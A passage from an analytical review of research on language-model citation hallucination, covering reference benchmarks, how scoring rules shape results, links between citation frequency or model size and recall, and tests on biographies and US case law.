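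The same seems to be true of venues. The venue was wrong in about 346 entries, but only 99 venues went to the judge. The matching rules had labelled all the others correct or missing, so about 250 entries, or 70% of the venue errors, must have had no venue. The 98% chance of a wrong DOI after a wrong venue therefore probably comes mostly from entries where the model left both blank. A model that found only a preprint, or couldn't find the paper, might well do that.

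One common venue error was to cite the arXiv preprint of a paper that had appeared at a conference, which does not involve confusing two papers. Other errors named a different venue, such as *Physical Review A* instead of *Physical Review Letters*.

Unreadable outputs have a smaller effect. In 23 entries, 22 of them from Gemini, the model did not search and returned text from which the software couldn't extract a BibTeX entry. Rao and Callison-Burch counted every field in these entries as missing. Excluding them would lower the chance that the title is wrong when the author is wrong from 71% to about 68%.

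So the matrix can help someone decide which entries to check, but it doesn't show that models often confuse one record with another. Showing that would require a matrix of substituted and fabricated values, without the blank fields. Blank fields are also much less likely to mislead readers, who can see that something is missing.

### What a test with search can show about memory

The models searched for 97.4% of the entries. Accuracy was 92.7% for popular papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for recent papers, which came out after the models' training data ended. Rao and Callison-Burch interpret the drop as a sign that the models rely heavily on parametric memory even when they can search. They also describe models that found the right paper and then seemed to rebuild its details from memory instead of copying them.

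Both are plausible, but the tiers don't isolate memory. Popular papers are easier to remember, but they are also easier to find on the web, and more pages give their full details. The gap between popular and recent papers also varied widely by model, from 9.7 points for Gemini to 38.7 for Claude. Since neither model could have stored the recent papers, differences in how well they search probably explain much of that variation.

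The most direct evidence on memory comes from 49 entries that GPT-5 wrote without searching. All but one were for popular papers, and 85.1% of the fields were correct. But GPT-5 determined when to search, and it may have skipped the search for the papers it could recall most accurately, so 85.1% is a poor estimate of its recall for popular papers in general.

High accuracy on the author field is weak evidence of memory, because the model could copy the first author's name from the prompt. The year, venue, volume and pages are better tests, since the prompt did not include them. Accuracy fell furthest for page numbers, from 93.2% for popular papers to 41.4% for recent ones.

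Search tools have improved quickly. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) asked three tools with search for papers relevant to eight research projects. With tools from mid-2025, 33% of 641 references were fully correct, 64% were real papers with at least one wrong field, and 3% were invented. When they repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5 in July 2026, all 40 references they checked were correct.

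Not all newer models cite papers accurately. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), five research agents, including ones based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, produced no hallucinated citations. Qwen3.7-Plus gave 60 different citations, of which 27 were invented, 31 were real papers with wrong details, and 2 had no errors. These results measure the model together with its tools, so a correct reference may not have come from the model's memory.

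### How the scoring rule changes the result

Rao and Callison-Burch's main rule counts an author field as correct if the first author's surname is right. In their comparison of scoring rules, author accuracy was 90.7% under this rule and 79.6% when every surname had to match. Also requiring the right order made almost no difference, so models that recalled every surname nearly always put them in order.

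Only part of that 11-point drop comes from false names. Of the 310 entries that passed the first rule and failed the second, 33% had a shortened author list, 17% had extra authors, and 23% (about 71 entries, or 2.5% of the benchmark) had mostly different names. The other 27% differed only in how a name was written. Those differences aren't errors, and they account for three of the 11 points.

Topaz and colleagues are stricter about invented names but more lenient about short lists. Each name the model writes must match the real one in the same position, but the model may stop after the first name and add "et al." A correct "Smith et al." therefore passes this rule but fails the all-surnames rule. This leniency favours models that write fewer names. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, got the authors right in 53.9% of its verifiable references, compared with 29.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o may have written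 longer lists, or GPT-3.5 may have recognised only famous papers, whose authors are easier to recall.

The choice of target record matters even more. For example, a reference may be correct except for its DOI, which leads to a different paper. Rao and Callison-Burch fix the target in advance, so they would count one wrong field. Topaz and colleagues start from the title and would call it a real paper without a working identifier, unless the model had also given a correct PubMed number. Hell and colleagues start from the DOI and compare the title, first author, year and journal with the paper it leads to. All four could then count as wrong, although only the DOI is.

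That may explain some of the 54 references in which Hell and colleagues found all four fields wrong. It may also help explain why the first author was wrong in 306 of the 399 mismatched references they could check field by field, even though models get the first author right fairly reliably in other tests. Their figures are inconsistent, however. The counts for each field add up to 716 errors, but the counts of how many fields were wrong in each reference imply 841.

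A single weighted score can also hide near misses. Zhao, Tang and Qian give the title 60% of the weight, the authors 20%, the year 15% and the venue 5%. A reference counts as existing if it scores at least 0.85 and as fabricated if it scores below 0.60. A reference with a perfect title, year and venue but entirely false authors scores 0.80 and falls in the middle category, "unresolved". A reference with the right title and authors but the wrong year and venue gets the same score.

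That category held between 36% and 61% of the references, depending on the model and prompt. Near misses did not make up most of it. The researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. A reference can partly match because the model recalled a real one with errors or because it made one up that happens to resemble a real one, and the total doesn't separate the two cases.

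Zhao, Tang and Qian also show that a field can satisfy the prompt without being right. When they asked for papers from a particular range of recent years, at most 2.7% of the references fell outside it. But the share that matched a real paper dropped from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. The models could take a suitable year from the request, so a year in the right range was not evidence that they had recalled a real paper.

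Some tests check only whether the cited thing exists. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, asked 33 models to cite statutes from memory. A statute citation has two main components, the law and the section. Of 19,815 hallucinated citations, 16,209 named a law that doesn't exist, and 3,606 (18%) named a real law with a section it doesn't have. Two small models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, produced most of the invented laws, so the proportions may differ for other models. The count leaves out citations that gave the right law and a real but incorrect section.

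## How often a fact appears in training text and how much of it is recalled

Language models recall some papers well and others hardly at all. The obvious explanation is that the details of a famous paper appear far more often in training text than those of an obscure one. Two studies from 2023 made this the standard view. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions about an entity more accurately when more training documents mentioned it. Mallen and colleagues found that models answered reliably only about popular entities and needed retrieved documents for the rest.

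Kandpal and colleagues counted mentions in training text, while Mallen and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a proxy. Most developers don't publish their training text, so studies of references usually need a proxy too, and a paper's citation count is the natural choice.

### Citation counts and GPT-4.1's references

Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely right, 68 matched a real paper but had at least one error, and 17 matched no known paper.

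For the real papers, Niimi also measured how close each reference came to the true record. A small language model turned both texts into vectors, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors gave a similarity score, with 1 for identical texts. Across 81 of the 83 real papers, this score had a correlation of 0.75 with the natural logarithm of the citation count. The fitted line is:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

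The line gives 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations (logarithm 4.61) and 0.94 for one with 10,000 (logarithm 9.21). Each tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.20. The line can't hold for the most cited papers, because it passes the maximum of 1 at about 20,000 citations.

The similarity scale is also lenient. One reference scored 0.80 although GPT-4.1 had invented the co-authors, venue, volume and pages.

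Niimi then fitted an S-shaped curve to the same data and reported two thresholds. The first is the curve's halfway point, at about 90 citations, which Niimi interprets as the start of a shift from making details up to recalling them. The second is 1,248 citations, the lowest count in a cluster of references with near-perfect similarity. Niimi says the model reproduces records almost word for word above that count.

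Neither threshold is a sharp cutoff. Every curve of this kind has a halfway point, whether or not anything changes there, and this one rises slowly, from 10% of its range at about 1 citation to 90% at about 6,000. The lowest count at which near-perfect recall occurred was 1,248, but errors still occurred above it. GPT-4.1 got the venue and year wrong for the paper on retrieval-augmented generation, which has 12,218 citations.

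Niimi also split the sample at the median of 818 citations and gave each reference 2 points if it was completely right, 1 if partly right and 0 if invented. The more-cited group averaged 1.245 and the less-cited group 0.725, which implies groups of 49 and 51. An invented paper has no citations, so all 17 inventions presumably fell into the less-cited group. Without them, the less-cited group's average rises to 1.09 and the gap shrinks from 0.52 to 0.16, so most of the gap comes from the invented papers. Only 15 references in the whole sample were completely right, so at least 34 of the 49 most-cited ones contained an error.

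### Which fields become reliable first

Niimi scored seven fields separately in the 68 partly correct references. References to more-cited papers had more correct fields (rank correlation 0.67), but the fields did not improve together.

| Field | Correlation with log citations | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.60 | Improves steadily from fairly low counts |
| First author | 0.50 | Improves steadily from fairly low counts |
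| Co-authors | 0.57 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
| Journal or conference | 0.37 | Almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations |
| Pages | 0.31 | Erratic even for highly cited papers |
| Volume | 0.25 | Erratic even for highly cited papers |
| Year | 0.04 | No relation |

Niimi proposes that titles and first authors appear in many kinds of text, while co-authors, volumes and page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. If so, a model could have seen a paper's title often enough to learn it but seen the page range too rarely. This would produce near misses even if the model never confused one paper with another. The explanation is plausible, but Niimi inferred the frequencies and did not count them in training text.

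The year does not fit this account well, since many citation styles put it right next to the first author's name. Niimi argues that the model seldom recalls a paper's year and instead estimates it from roughly when research on the topic was most active.

A simpler explanation is that the wrong years came from the prompt, which specified "recent" papers and used 2023 as the example year in its template. Niimi prints four faulty references next to the true records. GPT-4.1 dated all four 2023, but the true years were 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022. Copying the template year, or choosing a year that made the papers look recent, would produce the same errors.

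The choice of records also weakens the result for publication years. Niimi left out the 15 completely correct references, at least 12 of which were to papers in the more-cited group. This removed 15 correct years and pushes the correlation towards zero. Niimi's earlier paper on the same 100 references, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), listed the year among the fields that the model tended to reproduce exactly.

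Topaz and colleagues found that other models often get years right for references with a working identifier. A model may well guess the year of a paper it barely knows, but Niimi's data are weak evidence that it also guesses for papers it knows well.

Niimi's result for first authors seems to conflict with *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), the nine-model test in which authors were the least accurate field. Much of the conflict probably comes from scoring, because the nine-model test has a single author field, while Niimi separates the first author from the co-authors. GPT-4.1 nearly always got the co-authors wrong for papers with fewer than 1,000 citations, so requiring the whole list to be correct would have put authors among the least accurate fields in Niimi's sample too.

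The models and samples also differ. Niimi's field scores cover only real papers that one commercial model named. The nine-model test averages over everything its open models wrote, including invented papers, for which even the first author is often wrong.

### Model size and topic frequency

Frequency can't be the only influence on recall, because models of different sizes recall different amounts from similar training text. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The broadest topic was energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, and the narrowest was school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

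An automated service, SourceVerify, compared each field with real records, and the researchers combined the results into a score. A matching field adds its weight and a contradicted field subtracts it. For example, a reference with the right title and authors, the wrong year and venue, and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 0.2. The researchers then multiplied the score by a rating of the reference's relevance to the topic to get its quality. Because Smith co-founded SourceVerify, the other four researchers compared its results with the judgments of human reviewers. In 301 ratings, the service never marked a fabricated reference as real.

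The main analysis covers 16 models from four families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. The fitted formula is:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here S is the number of OpenAlex works on the topic and P is the number of parameters, which has to be in billions for the formula to reproduce the reported scores. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For two of the topics, the formula gives these values:

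| Model size | Mini-grid electrification (747 works) | Environmental science (247,835 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 70 billion | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 405 billion | 0.50 | 0.76 |

In this formula, making a model ten times larger has the same effect as multiplying the number of works on the topic by about 1,600. Frequency could still matter a lot, because the number of works on a topic is a crude measure of how often a model saw any one paper, and noise in a predictor usually shrinks its coefficient.

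The formula explains 60% of the variance (an R² of 0.60) across the 16 models and 24 topics. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 points. Smith and colleagues also report an R² of 0.74 to 0.94 within single families, but those fits are not comparable with the 0.60. They appear to relate each model's average score to its size, using six Llama models, four Gemma models and three each from Mistral and Qwen. Averaging over topics removes much of the scatter, and a line through three points often fits well. The same kind of fit across all 16 models has an R² of 0.79, so looking within a family improves the fit only modestly.

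The link with topic frequency holds in 37 of the 38 models, where quality was higher on topics with more works. The median rank correlation was 0.55.

The formula mainly predicts whether a model can name a real paper. When Smith and colleagues replaced the quality score with a yes-or-no check for the exact title of a real paper, the R² was again 0.60. The formula is therefore little help in predicting which fields will be wrong once the title is right.

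### The signal-to-noise argument

Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with superposition, the hypothesis that models store facts in overlapping directions. When a model reads out one fact, it gets that fact's own signal plus some interference from every fact that overlaps with it. Two random directions in a space with N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N. That is 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions and 0.005 with 40,000. The model recalls the fact if its signal is stronger than this noise:

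fᵇ > 1/√N

Here f is the fact's frequency in training and b is an unknown exponent. Repetition strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less noise because it has more dimensions.

Deriving the formula from this inequality requires three assumptions. The signal must grow as a power of the fact's frequency, the number of usable dimensions as a power of the parameter count, and the fact's frequency as a power of the number of works on its topic. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't test these separately. The third assumption is the most doubtful, because a topic with more papers also gives the model more papers to remember. Their noise term is also a simplification, since total interference depends on how many other facts are active and how strong they are.

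They chose the S-shaped function because it keeps the score between 0 and 1. It doesn't follow from superposition, and almost any theory in which recall improves with model size and fact frequency would predict a similar curve, so the good fit is only weak support for the hypothesis.

### Errors in smaller models

SourceVerify's categories show how the mix of errors changes with model size. Smith and colleagues report two shares for each Llama model, and the middle column below gives the remainder.

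| Llama model | Fully verified | In between | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion parameters | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| 8 billion | 30% | 28% | 42% |

Smaller models make more near misses, but these are a smaller share of their errors. The middle group, which contains the near misses, nearly doubles from the largest model to the smallest. Unverified references more than triple, so the middle group falls from 54% of all imperfect references to 40%. The true share of near misses is lower than these figures because the middle group includes doubtful references that SourceVerify passed to a person. Reviewers judged that 52 of the 66 such references in their sample were not real.

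The weakest models mostly seem to guess from a general pattern rather than retrieve details from the wrong record. Llama 3.2 1B wrote 215 references, and only 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971), with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

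Larger models also recall less-cited papers. The median citation count of correctly identified papers was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. This is consistent with greater capacity letting a model recall rarer facts. Some of the difference may also be due to topic, because small models succeed mostly on broad topics, where the best-known papers probably have more citations.

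Rare topics remain hard for very large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rural topic, although the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both numbers are far outside the range of the data.

Model size also predicts recall of facts other than references. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models on about 1,300 factual questions of varying obscurity. The logarithm of the parameter count explained 91% of the variance in accuracy.

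### Well-known and less-known disorders

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared topics within a single field. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one general and one on digital treatments. They looked up all 176 references in the reviews.

| Disorder | Invented | Real, with errors | Completely right | Total |
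|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 4 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) | 68 |
| Binge eating disorder | 17 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) | 60 |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 14 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) | 48 |
| All | 35 (20%) | 64 (36%) | 77 (44%) | 176 |

Depression is the most widely studied of the three disorders and body dysmorphic disorder the least, so the order fits the frequency explanation. GPT-4o invented papers at about the same rate for the two less-studied disorders, but its accuracy in describing real papers differed greatly between them.

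For body dysmorphic disorder, 7 of the 13 real references in the specialised review were completely right, compared with 3 of 21 in the general one. This comparison went against expectation, because the narrower topic should be rarer in training text. There was only one output per prompt, so the difference could come from a few papers the model happened to cite.

Among the real references, DOIs had the most errors (38%), followed by volumes and pages (30% each) and years (23%). Author lists were wrong in 15%, the lowest rate of any field. That rate is low partly because Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real only if both its title and its authors closely matched a publication. A reference with a real title but mostly invented authors could therefore be counted as fabricated.

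GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35 invented references. Of these, 21 led to real but unrelated articles and 12 did not work. A working DOI is no evidence that the cited paper exists. It also doesn't show that the model retrieved another paper's record, because a made-up DOI or PubMed number can happen to belong to another article.

### Counting facts in open training text

A few developers publish their training text, so researchers can count how often a fact appears instead of using a proxy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for OLMo-7B in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. For 1,197 facts in 12 languages, such as the capital of France, they counted the documents containing both the subject and the answer. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93.

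That figure is so high partly because a probability of recall describes a group of facts. Results for single facts, which a model either recalls or doesn't, vary much more. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall fact by fact. For English, the best rule predicted success for any fact found in at least 108 documents, and it was right 82% of the time. But the model answered roughly 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been right almost as often.

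Models correctly recalled some facts that were rare in a given language, mainly when the English version was common. The effect was limited and mostly involved names, but it means that counting only one wording of a fact can understate how much a model has learned about it.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined this problem within English by asking about the same entity under different names. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. The reverse happened with a footballer, whose sport the model got wrong under his full name, José García Castro, and right under his nickname, Pepillo II.

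For ten models, they then counted how often the training text mentioned each entity by any name and how often it mentioned the entity by the name used in the question. Both counts predicted accuracy. With the count for the question's name held constant, the correlation between total mentions and accuracy was between 0.06 and 0.20, so total mentions explained at most 4% of the remaining variation. This is a demanding test because the two counts overlap heavily and accuracy on each question is nearly all-or-nothing. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about predicting any single answer from frequency.

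In *LUMOS* (2026), Ye, Kim and colleagues compared common entities with ones whose names appear exactly once in the training text of OLMo 2. For rare facts, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 84%, while the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions scored 54%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model stores many rare facts that it fails to express, and that the gap narrows in larger models. The two scores measure different tasks, so the size of the difference means little. But the classifier's higher score is consistent with the finding by Calderon and colleagues that models often store facts they can't recall. If this also holds for references, a field of a rare reference could be stored in the weights but hard to retrieve.

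Even a direct count depends on what counts as an occurrence. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) requires both entities to appear in the same sentence, a stricter rule than Liu and colleagues use. But a sentence can contain both entities without stating the fact. For example, it can mention a researcher and a conference without saying that the researcher published there. None of these counts measures how often all the fields of a reference appear together, which would be the relevant quantity for recalling one.

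The counts are also less certain for models whose training text is undisclosed. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) applies counts from OLMo's training text to Llama and Qwen models, although nobody outside the companies knows how much their training text overlaps with OLMo's. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which covers 32 models, treats its frequency results as associations because a public collection may differ from the text a particular model was trained on.

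### Whether frequency is the cause

Frequency and recall clearly go together, but for references, several other things vary with citation count, including age. In *GhostCite*'s test, the share of invented references rose from 28% among those dated 2000 to 99% among those dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to collect citations and to enter training text. Some of the rise probably has another cause, since models may tend to give invented papers recent dates.

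A paper's age also affects the proxy. Niimi collected citation counts in October 2025, but GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. The counts therefore include over a year of citations missing from the training data, and these make up a larger share of the total for newer papers.

Results also varied by topic, with GPT-4.1 doing best on vision transformers and diffusion models and worst on graph transformers and LoRA, a method for adapting models with little compute. Niimi's correlation pools all 20 topics, so it may partly reflect differences between topics rather than the effect of citations on a particular paper. Comparing papers on the same topic from the same year would help separate the two.

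References to famous papers may also be easier to work out. Many of the best-known machine learning papers appeared at a few large conferences, where the volume number follows from the year. A model could correctly infer the volume number even if it had rarely seen the paper's full reference.

The most serious problem is that the model chose which papers to name. Suppose it can name 5 of 100 papers with 50 citations each, and 90 of 100 papers with 5,000 each. A study like Niimi's would include only the 5 and the 90. The 5 are likely to be unusual, perhaps because a popular blog post discussed them, and the model probably describes them better than it would describe the other 95. The study would overestimate what the model knows about little-cited papers and underestimate the effect of frequency. Niimi's 90-citation midpoint therefore doesn't give the chance that a model knows a particular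 paper with 90 citations. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose papers at every citation level in advance and ask the model for each one with search turned off. Rao and Callison-Burch chose papers in advance, but their models could search.

Citation counts also don't always reflect what makes a person or paper prominent. Li tested which researchers models recognise. Among some researchers with similar citation counts, the models usually recognised those whose work had had a broad impact, but often not those whose citations were spread over many incremental papers.

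Counting how often each fact appears in a model's own training text avoids the errors of estimating frequency by proxy, and more frequent facts still tend to be recalled better. This makes it likely that repetition itself matters but doesn't prove it, because common facts may also be easier to guess or may appear in clearer and more varied sentences. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to train a model on text in which they set the frequency of each fact themselves.

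## Tests on biographies, court cases and entities that resemble each other

Models might be unusually bad at references because few people write out a paper's volume and page range. Biographies and court cases are composite facts too, but their components appear more often in ordinary prose. Some tests use people or cases that are easy to confuse, so researchers can trace a wrong component to the record it came from.

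### Scoring a biography claim by claim

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT and ChatGPT relied on what they had learned in training, while PerplexityAI could search the web. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. "She was a Norwegian chemist born in 1890" would become three statements, giving her nationality, profession and year of birth. The annotators checked every statement against Wikipedia. A system's score is the share of supported statements in each biography, averaged over the biographies it agreed to write.

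Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Those systems are more than three years old, so the pattern of errors is more useful now than the scores. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the people mentioned most often to 16% for those mentioned least. PerplexityAI's score fell by half, even though it could look people up.

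Part of this decline may come from checking claims against Wikipedia. Its articles on obscure people tend to be short, so true claims about them are more likely to lack support. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checked biographies against both the web and Wikipedia, and Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. For methods that produced long answers, the share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia than with the web. If the two-fifths figure also held for the rarest people in the 2023 test, ChatGPT's 16% would correspond to 40% against the web, which is still only half its score for the best-known people.

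Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because biographies usually open with facts that training text often repeats, such as nationality and profession, and because an early error can lead to later ones.

Their labels contain some evidence for the second reason. Annotators marked a claim as irrelevant if it depended on an earlier unsupported claim or had nothing to do with the person. Irrelevant claims made up roughly 14% of InstructGPT's output and 10% of ChatGPT's. These two systems didn't use search and rarely made claims unrelated to the person, so most of their irrelevant claims followed from an earlier error. For instance, a model that credits an actress with the wrong film may go on to describe that film.

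As with references, one correct claim about a person is some evidence for the others. *It's All Training* (2026), which applies the same kind of scoring to 500 Wikipedia entities, calculates its margins of error by entity instead of by claim because the facts about one entity are correlated. But a vague answer can also score high, because it contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

### True claims about different people

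Checking claims one at a time can't show whether they all describe the same entity. Min and colleagues assume that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of their test, lists the same assumption. This assumption fails when two people share a name.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) describes a biography that Llama 2 13B wrote of a swimmer named Dick Hanley, which said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer was born in 1936, but the man who died in 1970 was a different Dick Hanley, known for American football. Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so it scores 100%, although no real person matches it.

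To compute their corrected score, they first group the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. They then find the real person who best matches each group and check every claim in the group against that person's page alone. The score is the share of all claims that pass.

Suppose a biography of "Ann Reed" makes five claims, three true only of a chemist and two true only of a judge with the same name. The original score is 5/5, or 100%. If the biography seems to describe one person, all five claims form one group, which is matched to the chemist, and the corrected score is 3/5, or 60%. If the biography makes clear that there are two Ann Reeds, the claims form two groups, each matched to its own person, and the corrected score is 100%.

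The method chooses the best match after the model has answered, which makes the scoring lenient. A user who meant the judge would find only two of the five claims correct.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | Original score | Corrected score | People a reader would identify | People the claims came from |
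|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The gap between the two scores measures substitutions, which are claims that are true of a namesake but not of the person the paragraph appears to describe. About one in six of Llama's claims were substitutions. The correction also reverses the order of Llama and Tulu. Llama copied more from its sources and so made fewer unsupported claims, but it mixed people up more often.

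However, the models drew these substitutions from the prompt, not from parametric memory. They received five Wikipedia passages, which covered an average of 2.2 people with the requested name, and were told to use nothing else. The page titles often distinguished the people, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". Binding can therefore fail even when the prompt contains every component, and rarity in training text doesn't explain that failure. Using a larger model didn't help much, as Llama 2 70B reached 86.4% on an automatic version of the corrected score, compared with 86.0% for the 13B model.

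### Court cases

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested what models remember about US federal case law. The researchers drew 5,000 decisions each from the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts, where most federal cases begin, and put 14 kinds of question to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. They asked each question separately, so a wrong answer about one detail of a case couldn't cause a wrong answer about another.

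The table gives GPT-4's error rates for five components when the prompt contained no sample answers. Refusals to answer don't count as errors, and one row leaves them out entirely.

| Component | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the case exists | 20% | 24% | 17% |
| Which court decided it | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Citation (volume, reporter and page) | 62% | 73% | 61% |
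| Citation, when GPT-4 gave one | 69% | 97% | 99% |
| Author of the opinion | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| Central holding | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

The holding is the legal rule that a decision establishes. No database lists holdings in a form that a program can check, so Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice, with some randomness in the sampling, and counted contradictions. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, but this method misses mistakes that a model repeats, so the true error rates are probably higher. The figures also come from only 100 cases per level.

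When Dahl and colleagues pooled the questions they could check against records, they found the fewest errors for the Supreme Court and the most for district courts. The table shows a clear difference between the Supreme Court and the lower courts. The difference between courts of appeals and district courts is less clear, because for GPT-4 it comes mainly from the question about which court decided the case. That question gets harder for a reason unrelated to memory, since the citation in the prompt reveals the level of the court, and there is one Supreme Court but there are 13 courts of appeals and 94 district courts.

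Refusals also distort the comparison. When the prompt included three sample answers, GPT-4 declined to answer 73% of the district court questions and gave wrong citations for nearly all the rest. Its error rate for district courts was still only 27%, compared with 69% for the Supreme Court, because refusals didn't count as errors.

Comparing only Supreme Court cases avoids the first of these problems. Dahl and colleagues ranked these cases by prominence, measured by their position in the network of citations between decisions. Errors became less common as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2 they fell sharply above the 90th percentile. Similarly, GPT-4.1 recalled the most-cited papers best in Niimi's sample of references. But legal influence doesn't always predict recall. Among the courts of appeals, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers often consider the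 most influential.

Every case in the main test was real, so the existence question measures a model's tendency to say yes as much as its knowledge. GPT-3.5 wrongly rejected only 0.4% of the real Supreme Court cases, but in a follow-up it also accepted 66% of invented ones.

When models misattributed a Supreme Court opinion, they often named a famous justice. Llama 2 named Joseph Story, an influential 19th-century justice, much too often, and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean. When the same few names turn up for many unrelated cases, the model is probably guessing a typical name rather than retrieving the record of one similar case, although each error would still count as a substitution because Story wrote many real opinions. GPT-4 named the right justice about 20% of the time, not far above the 11% expected from picking one of nine sitting justices at random.

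Dahl and colleagues also put near misses in their questions, asking about a dissent by a real judge in a real case in which that judge had not dissented. GPT-4 accepted the false premise for 69% of the Supreme Court cases and 84% of the appeals cases. Llama 2 almost never accepted it, but often because it denied that the case or the judge existed.

### Newer models and the law

Later models recall more case law. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, had models match a cited case to one of five holdings. Given only the citation, the strongest models picked the right holding about three times in four. Random guessing would be right one time in five, so a model could reach that score by recalling about 69% of the answers and guessing the rest. The share recalled may be lower, because a case name such as "In re Bernal" can hint at the subject. Choosing a holding is also much easier than stating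 it from memory.

In a second test, Demir showed the models the passage that cites the case and added the option "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, a similar holding from another case replaced the correct one, so "none of these" was the right answer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a holding anyway in 38% of those questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81% and the older GPT-4o mini in 86%. These are mostly small, cheap models running with little reasoning, so the leading models may well do better.

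All the holdings offered as options were real, so each of these errors attaches one case's holding to another case. These errors don't show how much resemblance contributes, because the replacements were about as similar to the correct holding as the ordinary wrong options were. Demir attributes the errors largely to training that rewards answering over admitting uncertainty.

Recalling citations is still hard for language models without search. For *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) described legal problems taken from 1,000 real opinions and asked 21 models for the cases the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. A real and relevant case counted as wrong if the court hadn't cited it, so the scores don't measure the rate of false citations.

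In another task, the models had to identify a court case from an anonymous description. Scores ranged from 34 to 74 out of 100, which Chen and colleagues describe as partial ability. But their scoring instructions give 2 points out of 5 for naming the wrong case, so a model that named the wrong case every time would score 40. Eighteen of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44. Only GPT-5 mini, with 74, clearly identified many of the cases.

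Models seem to make far fewer errors when they can choose which cases to cite. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting prompts. Early versions of GPT-4o improved substantially on GPT-3.5, but the trend didn't last, and GPT-5.1 gave false citations 6.57% of the time. That is far below GPT-4's rate of 61% to 73% when Dahl and colleagues asked it for the citations of randomly chosen cases. The models and tasks differ in other ways, but a model that drafts freely can cite the cases it recalls most accurately.

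### A famous paper merged with its neighbours

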